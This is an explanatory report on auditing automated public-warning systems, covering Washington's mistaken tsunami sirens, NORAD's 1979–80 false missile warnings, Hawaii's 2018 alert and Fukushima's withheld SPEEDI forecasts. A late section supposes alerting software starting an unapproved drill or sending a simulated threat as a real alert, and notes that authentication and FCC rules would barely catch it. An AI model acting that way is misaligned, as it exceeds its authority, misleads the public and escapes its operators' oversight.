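# Auditing automated emergency systems that may stage or hide threats

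## How public warnings are issued and how they can mislead

A public warning tells people in a given place about a present or approaching danger, and usually what to do about it. Authorities send warnings by siren, radio, television and phone, and software does a growing share of the work. An automated alerting system is software that detects or assesses a hazard and sends or proposes warnings or evacuation instructions to the public. The operator is the public body or company that runs the system and is responsible for its warnings, and a vendor is a company that supplies the software. Some earthquake systems send warnings without a human decision because the shaking is only seconds away. For most other hazards, people still decide whether to send a warning, based on what the software shows them.

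There is no documented case of an AI deciding by itself to stage or hide a public emergency. However, malfunctions, human decisions and AI incidents have led people to flee when there was no danger or stay put when they should have fled. The cause makes little difference to them at the time, but afterwards somebody has to work out whether a machine broke, a rule was bad or an official lied. That takes records the public normally cannot see. The practical question is who can get access to them, and it helps to know first which stage of issuing a warning produces them.

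### From sensor to phone

Tsunami warnings in the United States are a useful case because they pass through many steps, some handled by people and others by machines. The fullest account is *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026), which the Washington State Emergency Management Division compiled with nine other coastal states and territories.

Instruments do almost all of the detection. Seismometers pick up the earthquake, and a network of 39 deep-ocean buoys then confirms whether there is a tsunami and how large it is. A tsunami can take hours to reach the nearest buoy, however, and some buoys are out of service for months at a time. The data go to two warning centers that the U.S. National Weather Service staffs around the clock. The center in Palmer, Alaska, covers Alaska, Canada and the mainland United States.

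Software can distort a warning even as it is being issued. When a volcano near Tonga erupted in 2022 and sent waves across the Pacific, the Palmer center's software could not produce a bulletin without an earthquake magnitude. There had been no significant earthquake, so the first bulletin gave a magnitude of 1.0, and officials reading it could not tell what had caused the tsunami.

At the assessment stage, models forecast tsunami heights, and staff at the center assign each stretch of coast an alert level. A *warning* generally means that the forecast or observed height is above 1.0 meter (3.3 feet), or that the impact can't yet be estimated. An *advisory* covers forecasts between 0.3 and 1.0 meter, which are dangerous to swimmers and boats but unlikely to flood much land. A *watch* means that a large enough earthquake has happened but the wave is still unconfirmed. The lowest level, an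 *information statement*, requires no action. The software also limits how finely the center can divide the coast. Washington's roughly 3,000 miles of exposed shoreline form a single zone, so the open Pacific beaches and the sheltered inland waters get the same level.

Once the center issues a warning, other computers recognize the warning's code and activate the national channels without further human approval. These channels are broadcast interruptions, weather radio and the Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), a message sent to all compatible phones in a chosen area. Sirens, however, belong to states and localities, which set their own rules. Some sirens respond to the code automatically, some need an official at a console, and in American Samoa someone has to go to each siren and switch it on.

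Agencies write most of a warning's text in advance because there is little time to do so when a tsunami is approaching. A Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) is limited to 360 characters. The alert sent after an earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024 told recipients that they were in danger. About 8 million people received it, many of them well outside any hazard zone, and some who were already safe started driving. The roads jammed and several people were hurt.

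The reach of that message was a fault of **delivery**, the stage at which software only transmits the alert. A Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) passes from the sender through a federal gateway to the phone companies and then to the phones. According to *Types of Alerts*, a guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a modern WEA reaches at most a tenth of a mile beyond the target area. Tsunami alerts lack this precision because the warning centers' old software can draw only one shape at a time, with at most 20 corners (the WEA system accepts 99), so the centers alert whole counties.

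A warning can also be sent but not received. Salt Lake County Emergency Management's *Emergency Alerts & Warnings* lists reasons why one phone shows an alert and another nearby does not: a cell site is down, the owner is on a call, or the owner has turned alerts off. A complaint that "no warning came" is therefore weak evidence that none was sent. According to FEMA, newer phones keep alerts for at least 24 hours unless the owner deletes them, so a phone can provide evidence against the sender for about a day.

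**Cancellation** is the weakest step. The warning centers cancel watches, advisories and warnings, but the Washington State Emergency Management Division complained that they send no cancellation for information statements saying that the danger to a region is "still being evaluated", so local officials have to infer from silence that the danger has passed.

### Washington's sirens, 29 November 2026

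That complaint came from the agency that would, later the same year, set off every tsunami siren on its coast by mistake.

At 7:08 p.m. an earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Its magnitude was first estimated at 7.5, then revised to 7.4. Six minutes later the Palmer center issued a tsunami warning for part of Alaska. Washington was not in the warning area, but the center wrote in the bulletin that it was still evaluating the danger to other Pacific coasts. Staff at Washington's Alert and Warning Center read the bulletin and activated all 121 sirens, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026).

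People tried to evacuate, as years of drills had taught them. In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000, traffic stopped. KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) reports one resident's account of drivers going the wrong way and fighting over places in the queue. Another resident heard the announcement repeat many times but could not make out the words. One county's emergency line took more than 900 calls in 90 minutes. Clallam County's emergency managers learned of the alarm only when they heard it. The sheriff's all-clear appeared on the neighborhood site Nextdoor at 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the bulletin.

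Washington State accepted responsibility for the false tsunami siren, and its spokesperson wrote that well-meaning staff had seen the warning and acted before fully understanding it. Neither AI nor the Weather Service had any part in it. The Weather Service never issued a warning for Washington, and its tsunami warning coordinator said, "We are not pushing buttons that activate sirens" (OPB, *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, 2026).

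The state had made the decision alone, but the standard recording that follows the sirens says that the National Weather Service has issued a tsunami warning. The only clue for listeners was that no Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) arrived. In a real warning, phones, weather radio and broadcasts should all have carried the same news.

Divided authority let one office contradict the federal forecasters across an entire coastline, but it also meant that a second body, with its own records, could say within a day that it had not issued the warning. Where one operator detects the hazard, decides whether to warn, and writes and sends the message, there may be nobody who can do that.

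The apology makes the staff's share of the blame seem clearer than it is. State procedure requires at least two people to review a bulletin together before activating the sirens, and the state told The Sequim Post that it was still examining whether they had done so. But Washington State Emergency Management Division had already reported critical gaps in its duty officers' training, particularly in connecting the technical language of bulletins to the right action. It had also named the phrase "still being evaluated" as a source of confusion. It remains unproven that the phrase confused anyone on 29 November, but because the agency already knew of these problems, it has more to explain than human error. The state also had no procedure for telling residents that the sirens had sounded by mistake.

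### Four ways to mislead

The Washington sirens were a false alert, which is a warning about a threat that does not exist or a warning sent to people the threat does not concern. The opposite is a missed alert, which should have gone out but did not, or went out too late or at too low a level. When auditors check a system afterwards, it is more useful to classify incidents by what the public came to believe and how, which gives four cases.

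An exercise is a drill or test that uses simulated threat data or messages. Only a label distinguishes it from a real emergency, so people can mistake it for one if the label is lost. In May 2018 the tsunami center sent a routine test. A Weather Service spokeswoman told Insurance Journal (2018) that the message carried the correct test code, but that it was re-transmitted in shortened form without the code, which set off the Emergency Alert System on television and radio. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Alaskans heard the coast from San Diego to the Aleutians was under threat, and learned only at the end of the message that it was a test.

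A real threat can also be mistaken for an exercise. If a real warning is sent with a test code, receivers will handle it as a test. People can make the same mistake themselves. According to the Washington State Emergency Management Division's *Tsunami Siren*, the state's monthly siren test plays the Westminster Chimes and then a spoken test message so that nobody confuses it with the wail that signals evacuation. But once a year, during the October earthquake drill, the sirens play the wail itself. If a tsunami arrived that morning, people on the coast might take the real warning for the drill because the state had told them to expect the sound.

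Warnings can be delayed or withheld. Alerts after the Tonga eruption ran late because the monitoring network depended on earthquake signals that the volcano did not produce. In Guam and Alaska, no duty officer is on site around the clock, so a bulletin that arrives at night may wait. In the January 2026 minutes of Washington's state emergency communications committee (Washington SECC, 2026), a member reported hearing from around the country that a weekly federal test had gone out with an expired security certificate. Properly working receivers would have rejected the test. Rejecting it is good security, but those receivers would presumably also have rejected a real warning sent under the same certificate.

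A warning can be timely and contain no false statements but still mislead people if its alert level is too low, because they may read it and take no action. For some American coasts, the warning centers first issued information statements for the Tonga tsunami and the 2025 Kamchatka tsunami, then raised them to advisories or warnings. Those changes may simply reflect forecasts that improved with more data. On Washington's inner coast, the problem is permanent. Official alerts leave out large parts of Puget Sound and the waters around it, although modeling shows that a great earthquake on the Cascadia fault, just offshore, would send a tsunami along the state's whole coastline.

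### Malfunction, design and intent

Any of the four can happen in three ways. In a malfunction, a machine or a person fails to do what the rules require. In a design failure, everything works as its makers intended but the result still misleads, as with the county-wide WEA of 2024. In a deliberate deception, a person intends the public to believe something untrue. Concealment, which means deliberately withholding, delaying or playing down information about a real threat, belongs only to this last group. An alert missed through error is not concealment, even if it harms many people.

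Human error and software flaws can combine to cause a false warning. Four days before the stripped test code incident of May 2018, an official in Jefferson County, Washington, used a new phone app to try to test the county's sirens during the monthly test. Those sirens stayed silent, but the ones in neighboring Clallam County went off and played the live message ordering people to higher ground. The state blamed human error and a missing restriction in the app, according to Peninsula Daily News' *Human error blamed for tsunami warning glitches*. Because the inquiry looked beyond the official's mistake, the vendor changed the app. A separate Associated Press dispatch (2018) reported that the vendor added limits to stop one county from activating another's sirens.

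People other than the operator may also mislead the public deliberately. Minutes of Washington's State Emergency Communications Committee record a November 2025 hack of CodeRED, a commercial mass-alert system. Anyone who controls such a system could announce a false emergency or block warnings of a real one.

These causes look the same to the public. Suppose a flood warning reaches a town 40 minutes late. The system's log, the time-stamped record of what it received, computed, decided and sent, might show a malfunction, such as a river gauge that had gone offline. It might instead show a result of the system's design, such as a computed risk just below the level that triggers a warning. Or it might show that a finished warning was waiting for approval and an official left it unsent. The log would not show why. The official may have been concealing the flood or may have been away for an innocent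 reason, and only messages, phone records and testimony can establish which. But without the log, an investigator would not know to question the official. The discussion of audit laws covers what a log should contain.

Logs have limits even where they exist. Washington's records confirm that all 18 of Clallam County's sirens activated on 29 November, which shows that the equipment worked, but they don't record what two people in a control room thought the bulletin meant.

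### The alert threshold

The flood example turned on a number, and the choice of that number is probably the least visible decision in the whole process. An alert threshold is the probability or severity above which a system sends a warning. Decision theorists have a simple way of saying where it should lie, the cost-loss rule. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the loss that a warning would prevent, and *C* the cost of warning, which includes evacuation, lost work, accidents on the road and some wear on public trust. Staying silent costs *p × L* on average. Warning costs *C* whether or not the event happens. So the operator should warn when

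*p × L > C*, which is the same as *p > C / L*.

If a warning costs $2 million (*C*) and would prevent $100 million in losses (*L*), the threshold for issuing it is a 2% risk (*C*/*L*). At exactly that risk, an average of 49 out of 50 warnings will be false, and the 50 together will cost $100 million, the same amount the one correct warning saves. A well-run system with these numbers will therefore issue many false alerts, and an auditor can learn little from counting them without also checking *C* and *L*.

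Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 10%. When a storm has a 5% risk, the system issues no warning, even though the expected preventable loss is $5 million and a warning costs $2 million. Over 20 such storms, the operator saves $40 million in warnings and, on average, allows $100 million in preventable harm. A 10% threshold makes sense only if *C / L* is 10%, so with *C* at $2 million the operator is in effect valuing the preventable loss at $20 million, a fifth of its real size. No official ever said that the lives and houses at risk were worth a fifth of the usual figure, but the software applies that valuation every time.

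The operator could reply that the mistake is in *C*. If each false alert makes people less likely to leave next time, the true cost of a warning might be $10 million, and then 10% is correct. The threshold fixes only the ratio of cost to loss, so an outsider who knows the setting cannot tell whether the operator assumed a higher cost or a lower loss, or considered either. The worry about trust is real. After the Washington sirens, a city council member in Ilwaco told OPB that people might not believe the next alarm. But an operator who relies on this argument should have written it down before the storm, with an estimate of the cost.

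A change presented as new wording can also move the threshold for evacuation. In 2021 the National Weather Service announced that it would drop the word "advisory" from its messages because surveys showed that the public misunderstood it. Only tsunami warnings set off sirens and phone alerts. Without the advisory level, any coast expecting waves above one foot would have received the full evacuation response now reserved for waves above 3.3 feet. The coastal states objected that evacuations for such small waves would themselves injure and kill people. Their survey estimated that any change to the levels would cost about $12.6 million and take four and a half years, according to Washington State Emergency Management Division, and they asked the Weather Service to leave the levels alone.

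The rule also applies to the November sirens. State procedure prioritizes speed because minutes of evacuation time save lives when the fault is close by. A wave from the Aleutians leaves much more time. Even after a huge earthquake near Kodiak, which is closer, the first waves would take more than three hours to reach coastal towns, according to state modeling reported by OPB. Spending ten minutes rereading the bulletin would have barely reduced *L* and would have spared the coast all of *C*.

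### Who can demand the records

Checking any of this requires access to logs, threshold settings and internal messages. In an audit, in the strict sense, someone entitled to see a system's records and decisions checks them against a stated standard. Several other proceedings are loosely called audits, and they differ considerably in the access they provide. In the United States, that access is usually roughly as follows.

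| Kind of review | Who can demand records | Who must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own review | The operator holds its own records; it gets the vendor's only if the contract says so | Often nobody, unless a statute or a public-records request compels it |
| Outside audit | The auditor, within the terms of the contract or law behind the appointment | Depends on the same terms; government auditors normally publish |
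| Regulator's investigation | The regulator, from bodies under its authority | The regulator usually publishes its orders and penalties, sometimes with trade secrets removed |
| Legislative inquiry | The committee, by subpoena where it has that power | No general duty, though hearings are mostly public |
| Court case | Each side from the other, and from outsiders with the court's backing | The court publishes its rulings; much of the evidence can stay private, especially after a settlement |

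After-action reviews, which report on how an emergency was handled, are the most common check after an emergency and also the weakest. They are often written or commissioned by the bodies that handled the emergency. Such reviews can be frank, and the people who run a system understand it better than any visiting auditor. But the author chooses the questions, and it is easier for an agency to blame a tired duty officer than its training budget or its vendor.

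The division that set off the sirens in Washington State is also conducting the inquiry into them. The rule about two staff members and the admission that no procedure existed for a mistaken activation are on record because the state answered written questions from The Sequim Post, a local news site with no power to compel a reply.

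## Simulated attacks taken for real: US missile warning in 1979 and Hawaii in 2018

Washington's emergency managers are investigating their own mistake, but outsiders looked more closely at two earlier American false alarms, both of which began with a simulated missile attack. On 9 November 1979, test data appeared on live screens at the military's missile warning center. Two senators and Congress's auditors examined the military's failures. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for an attack and told the whole state to seek shelter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, examined Hawaii's failures.

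### Two kinds of sensor

The warning center belonged to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It warned commanders rather than the public, but it had the same stages as a tsunami warning: sensors, computers, people, and messages. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that there were two kinds of sensors. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and some minutes later radars tracked the missile itself. An event that caused a false reading in one kind would probably not cause one in the other.

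Four command posts watched the results: NORAD's, the Strategic Air Command's, the one at the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup. The satellites and one radar system sent data directly to all four. Data from the other sensors went first to NORAD, whose computers passed on the results.

When the sensors detected something unusual, duty officers at the four posts conferred. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. From January 1979 to June 1980 the officers held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America, nearly two a week, and another 3,703 over routine matters. Four cases in that period went to the second stage. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so the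 designers had accepted frequent false indications.

### 9 November 1979

In 1979, software was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, when the simulated attack appeared on the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. It also appeared at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

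The sensors exposed the error. After six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any launch, and the radar sites, when the warning center contacted them, saw no missiles either, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the test data on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD's confidence that there was no attack at eight. (A headline on a later National Security Archive posting, which gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400, has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. That contradicts the other accounts and is presumably a slip.)

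NORAD's investigators never established what caused the 1979 warning, the best-known case of a simulation taken for an attack. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault in the machine concerned. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The underlying design failure is certain, because NORAD was running simulated attacks on the computers that would have reported a real one.

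It is also unclear how high the alarm went. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. call that 250 and then 2,200 missiles were on their way. The archive dates the call to 9 November, so it treats as misleading officials' statement to the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Kimball (2019), however, dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the time of the call, since that day's false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. A fault was also writing 2s in place of zeros then, which would fit the figure of 2,200, though not 250. If Kimball is right, the archive loses its main evidence that the officials misled the *Times*.

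The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read that top US leaders had not known about the false warning, and he found that alarming in itself. He wrote to President Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters."

### The chip and the line test, June 1980

On 3 June 1980 the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines, so the planes could get away if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. The display then showed land-based missiles, and after another pause the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

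Within minutes every command post had decided the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would follow, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-stage conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the call also started the precautions that go with such a conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing was happening.

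The cause was a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to show that the lines worked. It used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, later famous for its 46-cent price, was part of the equipment that assembled these messages, and it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. This could cause a false alarm only because a single wrong digit turned the routine line check into a warning of nuclear attack. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the missile counts that the other posts saw.

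NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running the live system as it had run on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back. The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again saw false warnings of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that engineers had added a program to catch exactly this error, but that the program did not catch it at once. Brown's memo also mentioned a six-second false warning on 28 May that the public did not learn of until 2012.

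### Moving the tests elsewhere

In both years NORAD had been testing on equipment that also carried real warnings. Its main remedy was to build a second computer center in Colorado Springs, with a working equivalent of the 427M computer system and no electrical or physical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. The center cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Programmers could now overload and break the software there without causing a false warning that led bomber crews to start their engines.

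Several smaller changes probably helped as much. NORAD gave the line check an ordinary test format with no field for the number of missiles. It added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data it was based on, and a display that showed everything it sent. Its commander took over the release of all outgoing warnings. The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the change, the officer first had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors under most conditions.

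The two congressional reports differ in tone. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. They denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. It called the November and June failures preventable and blamed faulty procedures and software. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan went further, accusing defense officials of blaming cheap chips and careless individuals for organizational failures.

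GAO and Sagan have the better case, partly because of what the senators themselves found. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of when its equipment sent out false data, so nobody could check how reliably people had caught such errors. Its spokesmen thought the errors happened two or three times a year. The senators also asked whether controllers busy with stray data would have recognized a real attack that followed, but had no answer. In 1985 GAO reported that the false events had not stopped.

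Even so, both inquiries had access that few later investigators of public warnings have had. Hart visited the command centers, committee staff questioned officials at several headquarters, and the senators wrote both classified and public versions of their report. GAO drew on official documents and NORAD's written answers.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In Hawaii's missile drill, a supervisor was supposed to telephone the warning officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and the officers were supposed to respond by sending a test message that would stop at FEMA's gateway before reaching any phone or television. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency often ran the drill without telling the officers beforehand, because a real attack would come without notice. Presenting the FCC investigators' first findings to the commission in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018)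 said that other agencies ran unannounced drills only in special circumstances.

The night supervisor decided to run a surprise drill for the day shift just as it took over, when responding would be hardest. The day supervisor heard of the plan minutes before, thought the drill was for the departing night shift, and was out of the room when it began.

At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor played a recording over the telephone to three officers listening on speakerphone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the text in between was that of a real missile alert and included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". The others understood that it was a drill.

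The officer opened a menu that listed live and test templates together and chose a live one. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Officers saw the same question, on the same screen and under the same login, whenever they sent a test, and it did not show the text again. He clicked yes at 8:07. Phones, radios and televisions across the state carried the words "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." More than a million residents and visitors had reason to expect a missile, according to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*. The staff learned what had happened a minute later, when the officer's own phone sounded.

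No one along the way could have stopped the false Hawaii alert. Agency procedure did not require a second person to approve a missile alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate on behalf of the FCC that broadcasters and phone companies had no discretion to question one. A few stations failed to relay the message because their equipment was not set to forward it automatically, and McGinnis said that this was being corrected. The correction makes sense because a real missile warning has to get through, but it also removed the only accidental obstacle to a false one.

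NORAD's officers had been able to check a suspicious display against the sensors, but the people of Hawaii had nothing to check the alert against. Pacific Command, however, knew all along that nobody had fired a missile.

The origin of the contradictory wording is somewhat uncertain. Wiley treated it as the supervisor's departure from the agency's script. But Hawaii Public Radio's *False Missile Alert Investigation Released Miyagi Resigns* (2018) quotes Bruce Oliveira, the retired general who investigated for the state, as saying that the officers had practiced the protocol 26 times before. It is unclear whether he meant this wording or the drill in general. The wording was one person's mistake if the supervisor improvised it, but if officers had heard "this is not a drill" in 26 drills, the agency had been teaching them for months to ignore the sentence it would use in a real attack.

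### Thirty-eight minutes to a correction

The agency's leaders knew almost immediately that the alert was false. By 8:10 its director had told the governor and checked with Pacific Command. At 8:12 staff used the software's cancel function, but this only stopped equipment from repeating the alert. It didn't remove the message from phones or send an all-clear.

Oliveira told reporters that the officer who had sent the alert "froze" and a colleague had to take over, GantNews reported. Calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. The first public correction appeared on social media at 8:20, and the governor repeated it four minutes later. He later explained that he had not known his Twitter password.

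Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction over the same channels as the alert. They were unsure which type of message the rules allowed, so they called the federal agency at 8:30. Once they reached the right person, everyone agreed within 45 seconds on what was allowed. An official logged in at 8:31, wrote the correction from scratch and sent it at 8:45. The false alert had come from a template and had gone out two minutes after the phone rang.

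A template for false alerts would have saved most of those fourteen minutes, and a written procedure would have saved much of the time before that. The agency had neither because it had never considered that it might send a false alert. Afterwards, it wrote a template and began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test. It also asked its vendor to make the test screens look different from the live ones. Other vendors already did this with separate logins, color coding or watermarks.

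The FCC's investigators published a final report in April 2018 that made much the same recommendations to other agencies. It advised agencies to practice in a closed federal test laboratory and to issue any correction over every system that had carried the false alert. It also advised them to keep the words "this is not a drill" out of tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

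### The witness who would not talk

The officer who sent the alert refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators had to rely on a written statement he had given his employer, which passed it on to them. Wiley admitted that they could not fully judge the statement. The officer might have believed in the attack and sent the live alert on purpose, or he might have known it was a drill and picked the wrong line from the menu. Wiley noted that the officer had correctly recalled the words "this is not a drill", but this is weak evidence because he would have heard them in either case. The officer later said in public that he had been "100 percent sure" the attack was real, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

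Wiley did not mention any attempt to compel his testimony, and described the rest of the inquiry as cooperative. FCC staff interviewed the agency's leaders, the vendor and the phone companies, and the agency showed the staff how its software sent tests and alerts. The final report's account of the drill drew on the state's findings and the agency's recording of the message, according to a summary of the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

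The state's investigation was not independent either. Oliveira (2018) addressed *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* to Arthur Logan, the agency's director, who had appointed him and taken part in the response. Even so, the agency fired the officer, and its administrator resigned.

Whether the officer believed the attack was real matters more for discipline than for prevention. Requiring a second signature would have stopped the alert either way, because his colleagues knew it was a drill. A clearer test screen would have helped only if he had picked the wrong line by accident, since an officer who believes an attack is real will choose the live alert on any screen.

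### The rules in 2026

The FCC's rules on simulated and false alerts apply mainly to transmission. They forbid anyone to transmit the Emergency Alert System's tones, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorized test or a few other listed cases. A similar rule covers the Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) sound.

After the false alert in Hawaii, the FCC also set conditions for live tests, which use the same codes as a real emergency. The organizer must tell the public in advance that no emergency is taking place and must coordinate with broadcasters and local authorities. The message must identify itself as a test wherever the technology allows.

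The third rule requires a broadcaster or cable company to report a false alert to the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that it sent one. Government agencies "may" report one, under an order described in Radio Online's *FCC Adopts Rules to Further Strengthen Emergency Alerting*. If Hawaii's mistake happened again today, the radio stations that relayed the alert would have to report it to the FCC, but the agency that wrote it would not.

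In August 2025 the FCC opened what it called a ground-up review of public alerting. The first result, the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), came in June. The commissioners declined to overhaul the system but required broadcasters and cable companies to use strong passwords, update software promptly, and put firewalls around equipment that can air alerts. Hackers had been breaking into poorly protected radio equipment to broadcast fake alert tones and racist audio. The requirements take effect 60 days after official publication, according to Baich's *FCC Advances Modernization of the Emergency Alert System* (2026).

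The FCC also ended a proceeding from 2022 in which it had proposed that broadcasters report break-ins to their alert equipment. Broadcasters had complained mainly about the cost and liability of detailed security plans, which were another part of the proposal. The decision may be reasonable as regulation, but it leaves investigators without records they might have had.

Other FCC proposals, not yet adopted, would require broadcasters to authenticate every alert before transmitting it, give each alert a unique number so that equipment can block duplicates, and let stations replace their dedicated alert hardware with software. The public could comment until 31 August 2026 and reply until 29 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Wireless Emergency Alerts, the Emergency Alert System*.

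### If software started the exercise

An agency could easily have software schedule drills and write the scenarios, and the software could then start a drill that nobody had approved, though no such case is known. How far the FCC's rules would apply depends on where the simulated threat appeared.

Suppose first that the software broadcasts an unannounced test with real emergency codes. This would break the rules whether a person or the software started it, because nobody would have warned the public, but it would be hard to decide who broke them. The ban covers a person who transmits the tones or causes their transmission, which might mean the agency that gave the software its access, and conceivably the vendor. The stations that relayed the test automatically would also have transmitted it, although they could not have known that no official had ordered it.

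If the software sent its scenario as a real warning, the result would be a false alert like Hawaii's. The 24-hour deadline would begin only when a station discovered the error, and the station would probably learn of it from the agency. Authentication would not help much, because it proves that an alert comes from an authorized sender, and software using the agency's own credentials is one. Hawaii's false alert would have passed the same check. The FCC's tone rules would not apply to sirens that the software set off directly, as Washington's staff did by hand.

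In the third possibility, which is closest to what happened in 1979 and at the start of the Hawaii drill, the simulation stays inside the control room. The software puts an invented flood or missile on the duty officer's screen, or places a convincing call, and the officer sends a real alert in good faith. Until then, nothing has gone on the air and no FCC tone or live-test rule applies. The helpful precautions are a separate test system, a supervisor who knows about the drill, and a second person to approve the alert. The FCC has recommended these to state and local agencies. NORAD's commanders made the equivalent changes compulsory, but only for their own command.

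## The radiation forecasts withheld at Fukushima in 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors overheated, and radioactive material escaped for days. A simulation system called SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information) forecast where the material would go. Government offices received the forecasts from the first afternoon, but the public saw none until 23 March. The simulation tracked the danger fairly well, but officials set it aside because one of its inputs was invented. At Cheyenne Mountain and in Hawaii, by contrast, people took a simulation for a real attack.

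### What SPEEDI computed

SPEEDI was the last of three stages. Instruments at the plant would send data on the state of the reactors, and a second system would use the data to estimate the release. SPEEDI would combine that estimate with weather and terrain to predict how much radiation people in each place would receive. The government's emergency manual of 2000 called these forecasts basic information for deciding on evacuation, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023).

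The plant data stopped within minutes of the earthquake. *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, by the cabinet's investigation committee (ICANPS), traced the failure to a device that relayed the data from a building with no emergency generator. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had tried to connect the device to a backup battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. A longer cable would have provided about two more hours of data at most, because the government's own data line failed the same afternoon.

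The center that ran SPEEDI for the science ministry therefore entered a token release of one becquerel per hour. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) This is useful because the predicted concentration is proportional to the release. If *u* is the concentration that the model gives a town for the token release, and *Q* is the true release in becquerels per hour, the town's real concentration is

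*C = Q × u*.

Without *Q*, nobody could tell from the map whether a town's dose would be trivial or dangerous. But *Q* is the same for every town, so if *u* is 50 times higher in one town than in another, *C* is too. The map therefore showed the plume's direction and the relative danger along it.

That comparison holds for material released in a single hour. Over a day the wind changes direction, and the worst-affected town is the one downwind when the reactors release the most material. The forecasters could not know in advance which town that would be.

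### Who had the forecasts, and when

The chronology below combines ICANPS's account, press reports, and delivery times that Masamichi Chino gives in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Chino works at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which developed SPEEDI. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was the nuclear regulator at the time.

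| March 2011 | Forecasts | Orders and evacuees |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hourly forecasts start at 4 p.m. and go to government agencies | At 9:23 p.m. the government tells everyone within 3 km to leave |
| 12 | NISA receives a forecast for the venting of reactor 1 at 1:42 p.m. and one for its explosion at 4:49 p.m. | The evacuation zone grows to 10 km, then 20 km. Namie moves its town hall and the residents nearest the plant to an outlying part of the town |
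| 14 | The science ministry sends forecasts to US forces | A NISA official tells the public not to be overly alarmed |
| 15 | The local response center receives a 24-hour forecast at 2:32 a.m.; NISA receives one at 6:51 a.m. showing contamination to the northwest | At 11 a.m. the government tells people 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors. Namie's evacuees move again, to Nihonmatsu, about 50 km inland |
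| 16 | Senior officials divide up radiation monitoring; nobody mentions SPEEDI | |
| 23 | The Nuclear Safety Commission publishes a forecast | |

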